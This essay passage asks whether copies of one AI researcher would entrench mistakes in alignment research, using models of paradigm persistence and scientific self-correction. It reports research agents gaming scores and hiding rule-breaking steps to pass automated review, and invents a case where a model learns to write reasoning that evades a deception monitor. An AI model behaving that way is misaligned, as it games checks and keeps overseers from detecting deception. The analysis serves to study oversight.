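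*Automated Alignment Researchers* (August 2026), which has the same title as Anthropic's earlier report, measures recurring errors in automated research more directly. Its agents tried to reduce ten known alignment failures. Monitoring detected cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, and most cases were of three types. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, some built training data to imitate the test, and some hid a rule-breaking step so that the method would pass automated review.

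Repeated errors are easier to look for once someone knows about them, so in that respect a field of copies might be easier to police than a field of people. But the figure covers only the cheating that monitoring caught. It also doesn't show how often several agents honestly reach the same wrong conclusion, which would be more like an entrenched mistake.

Existing tests can score the failures studied in these experiments, which is one reason Anthropic considers the experiments suitable for automation. Much of alignment research has no such tests. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that on tasks where human judgement is unreliable, automated research will contain systematic errors that nobody detects, even if the AI systems aren't trying to sabotage it. They add that people could combine correct results into an overconfident safety assessment.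 For example, five otherwise sound studies that all rely on the same flawed test would look like five separate reasons for confidence. The paper doesn't measure this danger, but the arithmetic above shows why it is plausible.

### What developers can do with a copy

Developers could restart a copied researcher from a state before it adopted an assumption, give it new evidence, and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. They could repeat this hundreds of times, changing one piece of evidence each time. The results might show that a conviction came from the order in which the researcher met the evidence. Nobody could run this experiment on Ostwald or Planck. But if the assumption was already in the writings or the original training data, no earlier state of the copy would be free of it.

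A laboratory could also assign half of the copies to attack the lead researcher's favourite theory, with the same computing power as the half defending it. Human fields seldom give critics equal resources. However, the copies will tend to find the same objections that the original would have found. Those may be enough to expose a careless argument, but the copies may never raise an objection that depends on evidence unfamiliar to them.

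AI could make old results much easier to check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports on CORE-Bench, a test in which AI systems try to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. The systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. A laboratory could therefore routinely use AI to recheck its old papers. This would catch faulty calculations, but not a bad assumption about what the data mean.

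A copy may also have no career to protect, so unlike Messeri's young geologists, it could in principle argue for an unpopular idea as soon as the evidence favoured it. But training can create a similar pressure to conform. The agents that hid rule-breaking steps had no careers, yet they behaved as if passing review mattered more than following the rules. If developers reward copies for answers the lead researcher approves of, the copies may learn to agree with that researcher.

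Switching off a model is also practical. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model because of early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. The computing power used for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the following week, and about 85 per cent of the freed computing power went to other models. This somewhat resembles the death of a star scientist, which frees money for other people. But the computing power stayed within the same company, and the restriction had nothing to do with a scientific mistake.

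### What a successor inherits

A star scientist may lead a field for decades, but a general AI model may do a laboratory's main work for only a few months before a newer one replaces it. Anthropic's nine copies ran on Claude Opus 4.6. On 9 June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5, which Simic, in *Gian Segato, Anthropic*, describes as much faster than Opus 4.8. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had published a safety report on Opus 5.5 by late September.

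Whether this counts as turnover depends on what the next model learns from the last one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves. OpenAI sorts its agents' work into categories that include writing code and building datasets, and the amount of work in every category grew between January and August. An older model could therefore pass on its mistakes through the data it prepares, the tests it writes, and any papers it writes that end up in its successor's training data. If an old model wrongly treats a certain kind of answer as safe, a successor trained on its ratings may learn to do the same. The figures don't show how many mistakes models pass on in these ways.

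Under the MIRI proposal, an imitated researcher's views could also persist because developers would rebuild the replica from the same person's writings on each new language model. The new model might reason better and notice contradictions in those writings, but its training would still reward it for sounding like their author. A living researcher who changed their mind could write a correction for the next version to learn from. Once the researcher had died or stopped writing, nobody could add a correction without departing from the imitation.

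Planck expected the next generation to grow up familiar with the new truth, but a successor model is trained on its predecessor's work, which makes it more like a star's student than an outsider. Its training data may also cover far more literature than any student reads, which could make it more like the newcomers in the death studies, who drew on work that the star's field had ignored. A developer could test whether the predecessor's work or the wider literature has more influence by training two successors, one with the old model's papers and ratings and one without them, then testing both on claims that later experiments had settled.

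## How long a mistake lasts when the lead researcher never leaves

If a lead researcher is copied, their mistakes could last as long as anyone uses the copies, but one good argument might also persuade all the copies at once. Formal models of science suggest that the departure of leading scientists alone corrects fewer mistakes than Planck thought. Better tests matter more, provided researchers use the results to decide whose work to support. Alignment research has few good tests for its hardest questions, so a laboratory run by copies would need a deliberate substitute for its leader's departure.

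### Why a false theory can outlive its believers

*Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2018) models a field divided between two paradigms, or general theories. One describes the world better, but nobody knows which. Senior scientists train students, who adopt their teacher's paradigm and keep it for life. A randomly chosen senior scientist then decides whether each student gets tenure.

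The better paradigm leads to better research on average, so an unbiased judge would reject fewer of its followers. Akerlof and Michaillat define a field's "power", by analogy with a statistical test, as the chance that such a judge rejects a follower of the worse paradigm. They assume that real judges also slightly favour students who share their paradigm.

Let α be the chance that an unbiased judge rejects a follower of the better paradigm, and β the chance that one accepts a follower of the worse. The bias ε raises or lowers these chances depending on who is judging, and σ is the share of senior scientists who hold the better paradigm. The acceptance rate for the better paradigm's students minus the rate for the other students is then

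J = 1 − (α + β) × (1 + ε − 2εσ).

When J is positive, the better paradigm gains ground. When J is negative, it loses ground.

Suppose unbiased senior scientists would accept 60 per cent of the better paradigm's students and 50 per cent of the others. With a bias of 0.2, they reject students of their own paradigm 20 per cent less often than they would if unbiased, and students of the rival paradigm 20 per cent more often. If only a tenth of senior scientists hold the better paradigm, 54 per cent of its students are accepted, against 58 per cent of the others. The better paradigm then shrinks until it disappears. In this example, it survives only if it starts with more than 22 per cent of the senior scientists.

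The model was partly inspired by flour beetles, which eat their own species' eggs but prefer those of other species. When entomologists put two species in a jar, one always died out, and sometimes it was the fitter one.

Retirement doesn't affect which paradigm wins, because supporters of both retire at the same rate and the rate cancels out when we compare the two paradigms' growth. If the number of posts is fixed, faster retirement only speeds up the field's move to the paradigm that was already winning. The deaths Planck described would have the same effect.

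To escape, a field needs more power. The power required is

α + ε(1 − 2σ) / (1 + ε(1 − 2σ)).

In the example, the power of tests has to rise from 50 to about 54 per cent when a tenth of senior scientists hold the better paradigm, and to almost 57 per cent when hardly any do. If nobody holds it, better tests can't help, because there are no students who hold it to promote. A laboratory of only copies of one mistaken researcher would be in that position, and someone would have to persuade the copies or bring in other people.

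Akerlof and Michaillat describe two ways that power can be low. The first is that good evidence doesn't exist yet. Copernicus published his sun-centred system in 1543, but it won few converts for almost a century. Belief in it spread rapidly after Galileo's telescopes showed the moons of Jupiter and the phases of Venus, which were hard to reconcile with the old system.

In other cases the evidence exists but doesn't influence careers. William Halsted introduced radical mastectomy, a debilitating operation for breast cancer, in the United States in 1892. In 1961 Crile published statistics suggesting that patients lived just as long after much smaller operations, yet in 1968 surgeons still used radical mastectomy for 86 per cent of surgical treatments. A large randomised trial confirmed Crile's finding in 1981. By then almost ninety years had passed, more than twice the length of a surgeon's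 career. Many of the operation's supporters must have retired or died, but trainees had qualified by showing they could perform it.

The model's main weakness is that it assumes nobody changes their mind. Akerlof and Michaillat attribute this view to Kuhn, but he thought most scientists could be persuaded eventually, and most of Darwin's British colleagues were. So the model shows how a false belief could persist no matter how many scientists die, but not how often this happens. Its mechanism may apply inside companies too. *Beetles*, an earlier version of the paper, argues that the same bias can let "the wrong-minded" capture the top of a hierarchical organisation.

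### Leaving because the results run out

Scientists may also abandon a line of research because it stops paying. Bramoullé and Saint-Paul (2007), in *Research Cycles*, model scientists who divide their time between adding to existing fields and founding new ones. Leaving citations aside, the value of another paper in an existing field is

ω − b × ln(n / n₀),

where ω is the field's potential, n is the number of papers it has, n₀ is the number it started with, and b measures how quickly returns fall. Scientists move on when this value drops below what they expect from founding a new field.

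In the main simulation, ω ranges from 0 to 1, b is 0.3, and time spent founding a field is worth 0.35. Scientists leave the most promising field when its literature has grown to about 8.7 times its original size, because 1 − 0.3 × ln(8.7) = 0.35. They leave an average field at about 1.6 times.

Bramoullé and Saint-Paul prove that a period in which everyone works on existing fields must eventually end. Such periods keep returning, alternating with bursts of new fields, if an hour spent founding fields draws more than an hour of follow-up work in the next period. If it draws less, research can settle into a steady mixture of founding fields and working on existing ones. Rewarding citations makes the cycles less likely, because founders gain the most from later papers that cite them.

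The published version of *Research cycles* (Bramoullé and Saint-Paul, 2010) says that its analysis provides "a rigorous foundation" for Kuhn's theory. But nobody in the model believes anything false. Scientists know exactly how much another paper is worth, and they leave the field when it is worth too little.

Copies might exhaust a line of research faster than people do, since they could write nine times the original literature in months. That would help if the mistake made results increasingly hard to find, but not if the people or programs judging the results shared the mistake, because the work could keep looking valuable indefinitely.

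### When stubbornness helps

A community can also go wrong by changing its mind too quickly. Philosophers have simulated this with scientists who choose between two research methods with unknown success rates. Each scientist uses whichever method has looked better so far, and learns from their own results and those of some colleagues. An unlucky run of results can persuade everyone to drop the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would expose the error.

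A mistaken finding seems to have held back research on stomach ulcers for decades. In 1954 a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach. The study used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly, but the result looked convincing, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea about thirty years later, and it turned out to be right.

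In the simulations, stubborn scientists can prevent this error by continuing to use an unpopular method until its merits show. But if their beliefs are too firm and they also see little of one another's work, they may still disagree after 10,000 rounds. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many arrangements help groups in the same way, by keeping several possible solutions under consideration until the group agrees. Its examples include individual inertia and sparse social networks.

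A stubborn lead researcher can therefore be useful in a field where other people are stubborn about other ideas. A thousand copies of that researcher would all be stubborn about the same idea, so nobody would defend the rival ideas.

### A half-life for mistakes

A simple calculation shows how departures and persuasion combine. Suppose that researchers who hold a mistaken belief leave at a rate d per year and that someone replaces each of them. A successor drops the mistake with probability p. Those who stay drop it at a rate c per year. The share of mistaken researchers then halves every

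ln 2 / (d × p + c) years.

The rates in the table are invented, except for the value of c in the last row.

| Situation | d | p | c | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal departures, slow persuasion | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 16 years |
| Normal departures, no persuasion | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0 | 29 years |
| Normal departures, but most successors keep the mistake | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 27 years |
| No departures, slow persuasion | 0 | – | 0.02 | 35 years |
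| No departures, persuasion as fast as among Darwin's readers | 0 | – | 0.14 | 5 years |

When persuasion is slow, ending departures more than doubles a mistake's half-life, from 16 to 35 years. But departures help much less if the successors learned from the people they replace, as Akerlof and Michaillat assume. When persuasion is fast, departures hardly matter. Hull and his coauthors found that 17 of 67 British scientists still rejected evolution ten years after Darwin's book. If nearly all of them had rejected it at first, c, the yearly rate of persuasion, was about 0.14, and adding normal departures would shorten the half-life by less than a year. This is probably a high value of c, because evolution had strong evidence behind it, and c is close to zero for a mistake that nobody has noticed.

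Now suppose that copies of one researcher do 90 per cent of the work, and that everyone, including the copies, starts out mistaken. If nothing persuades the copies, the mistaken share of the work can't fall below 90 per cent, however quickly the other researchers learn. After 16 years it would still be 95 per cent. If one argument persuades the original researcher, and the developers update every copy to match, the share can fall from 100 to 10 per cent at once.

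Copies of one researcher therefore either all drop a mistake or all keep it. Suppose each human researcher has a 2 per cent chance per year of being persuaded. After 35 years, about half of them would have dropped the mistake. If a copied researcher had the same chance, it would be about equally likely that all the copies had dropped it or that none had. The average share is the same, but persuasion would probably speed up in the human field because it would have early converts, which the copies would lack, to gather evidence and argue with the rest.

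Calendar years may also be the wrong unit for measuring how long copies' mistakes last. If more thought is enough to expose a mistake, copies that think fast might find it in weeks. But if exposing it requires evidence that doesn't exist yet, such as how a more capable AI system behaves, thinking faster wouldn't bring the answer much sooner.

### Which case does alignment research resemble?

Some people in alignment research have applied Planck's remark to their own field. They argue that young researchers can be as conservative as old ones, because newcomers who want to solve the problem also need careers, and so choose established topics over ideas that sound ridiculous.

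A 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers offers some support. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that most didn't think current research was on track to solve alignment, or that it covered the plausible approaches well. Yet they were most enthusiastic about two established areas, testing what models can do and studying their inner workings. AE Studio suspects these areas attract people because progress there is easier to measure and brings more prestige.

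AE Studio recruited almost all the respondents through posts on two online forums. Most were under 30, and only about 40 per cent had been involved in alignment for two years or more. In an open letter, AE Studio calls them "top alignment researchers" and says that fewer than one in ten expected today's methods to solve the core problem before AI reaches general human ability. "Top" seems a stretch given how little experience most of them had, although 18 per cent were leading or helping to lead an organisation. AE Studio also has an interest in the answer, because it openly wants to pursue neglected approaches, and a failing field would be a good reason to fund them.

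Opinion has become more mixed since the survey. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, one researcher quit his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. Alignment researchers evidently change their minds without anyone dying. But no single result seems to have settled the matter the way the 2012 contest did for image recognition, and the article argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

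Whether the field can correct itself depends largely on its tests. Some alignment questions have clear scores, but the most important one is whether a method will still work on systems that people can't reliably judge, and nobody can score that directly in advance. Tests of that question probably have low power, in Akerlof and Michaillat's terms.

So far, AI does much better where good tests already exist, which may limit its ability to supply better ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

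METR's results from the same month are similar. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the skills AI needs for AI research are also getting harder to measure. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

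These results may soon be out of date, because the models are improving quickly. For now, though, copied AI researchers seem likely to speed up the parts of alignment research where mistakes are easiest to catch, and to help least with designing tests for the mistakes that are harder to catch.

### One mistaken assumption, from start to finish

An invented case shows where a correction could fail. A lead researcher concludes that any AI model planning to deceive people will reveal the plan in its written reasoning. The evidence is good at first, because in 200 tests on small models, every deceptive answer came with reasoning that mentioned the deception.

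Within a month, copies of the researcher have built a monitor that reads models' reasoning and flags suspicious passages. Other copies use it to measure whether new training methods reduce deception. By the end of the year, the copies have written eighty papers that all rely on the monitor.

In the third month, an outsider reports that a model gave false answers in 6 of 1,000 runs while its reasoning looked innocent. The copies that review the report suggest that the model was simply wrong in those six cases. Their explanation is reasonable, since most surprising results turn out to be errors. Repeating the test would take computing power from work that is going well, so nobody does it. The lead researcher's departure at this point would help only if the successor took the report seriously.

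The laboratory then trains its next model on reasoning that the monitor has approved. The model learns to write reasoning that doesn't set off the monitor, and the number of warnings falls almost to zero, which the copies take as success. From then on, acting on the mistake produces results that seem to confirm it, so the research shows no sign of stalling.

To expose the mistake, someone needs a test that doesn't rely on the monitor. A separate team could secretly train twenty models to lie about facts the team knows, mix them with ordinary models, and ask the copies to use the monitor to pick out the liars. If it missed fourteen of the twenty, the copies would have a strong reason to change their minds, and all of them could do so that day. Without such a test, the first clear evidence might be an accident after a model is released.

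Fixing the consequences would take longer than correcting the belief. The laboratory would have to recheck all eighty papers and decide whether to keep using a model that had learned to hide its reasoning.

### Substitutes for death

A laboratory could give its lead researcher a fixed term. If it replaces the leader every five years and each successor has an 80 per cent chance of dropping a given mistake, the mistake will probably end at the first change. If each successor learns mainly from the previous leader's papers, the chance might be only 5 per cent. It would then take fourteen changes, or seventy years, before correction became more likely than not, unless someone persuaded a leader sooner. The human evidence for term limits is also weak, since the deaths of the oldest star scientists had almost no effect on who entered their fields. A fixed term would be less of a loss with copies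 than with people, because colleagues could still consult a retired copy, although its views would then keep some of their influence.

Scheduled replacement does more if the laboratory decides in advance where the next leader will come from, for example a group that doesn't share the current leader's main assumptions. People outside the copied researcher's circle would have to choose, because the copies would probably favour a successor who agreed with them. A public date would also give outsiders time to prepare. In the study of 452 deaths, entry by outsiders was, if anything, larger when the death was expected. A company might still be reluctant to replace a system that seemed to be performing well, especially if its competitors weren't replacing theirs.

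Reserving money and computing power for outsiders doesn't require anyone to leave, so colleagues keep the leader's help. It also keeps the rival view from disappearing, and better tests can't revive a view that nobody holds. But the result depends on who awards the money. In the earlier example, the better paradigm shrank when most of the judges assessing its students were hostile. If each side judged only its own students, 68 per cent of the better paradigm's students would succeed, compared with 60 per cent of the other's, so the better paradigm would grow from any starting share above zero.

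Such a rule would also protect bad ideas, and most unusual ideas are probably bad. So the reserve should be small, and outsiders should have to say in advance what result would make them give up. Money might not be enough, since Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders stayed away from stars' fields even though few stars controlled grants. Outsiders would also need access to the company's models, or they couldn't run a test like the one with twenty liars.

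The restarts described earlier could also substitute for a departure. If developers retrained the AI researcher without the papers that assert a disputed belief, the new version would resemble a successor who has the leader's skills but no stake in that belief.

Choosing which beliefs to remove is difficult. If the researcher's work rests on 200 assumptions and the laboratory can test ten a year, a mistaken one will go untested for about ten years on average. At fifty a year, the average falls to two years. Both figures apply only to assumptions that someone has written down, and the most dangerous ones may seem too obvious to list. The copies would struggle to find those because they all take the same things for granted, so the laboratory would need outsiders to tell it what to test.
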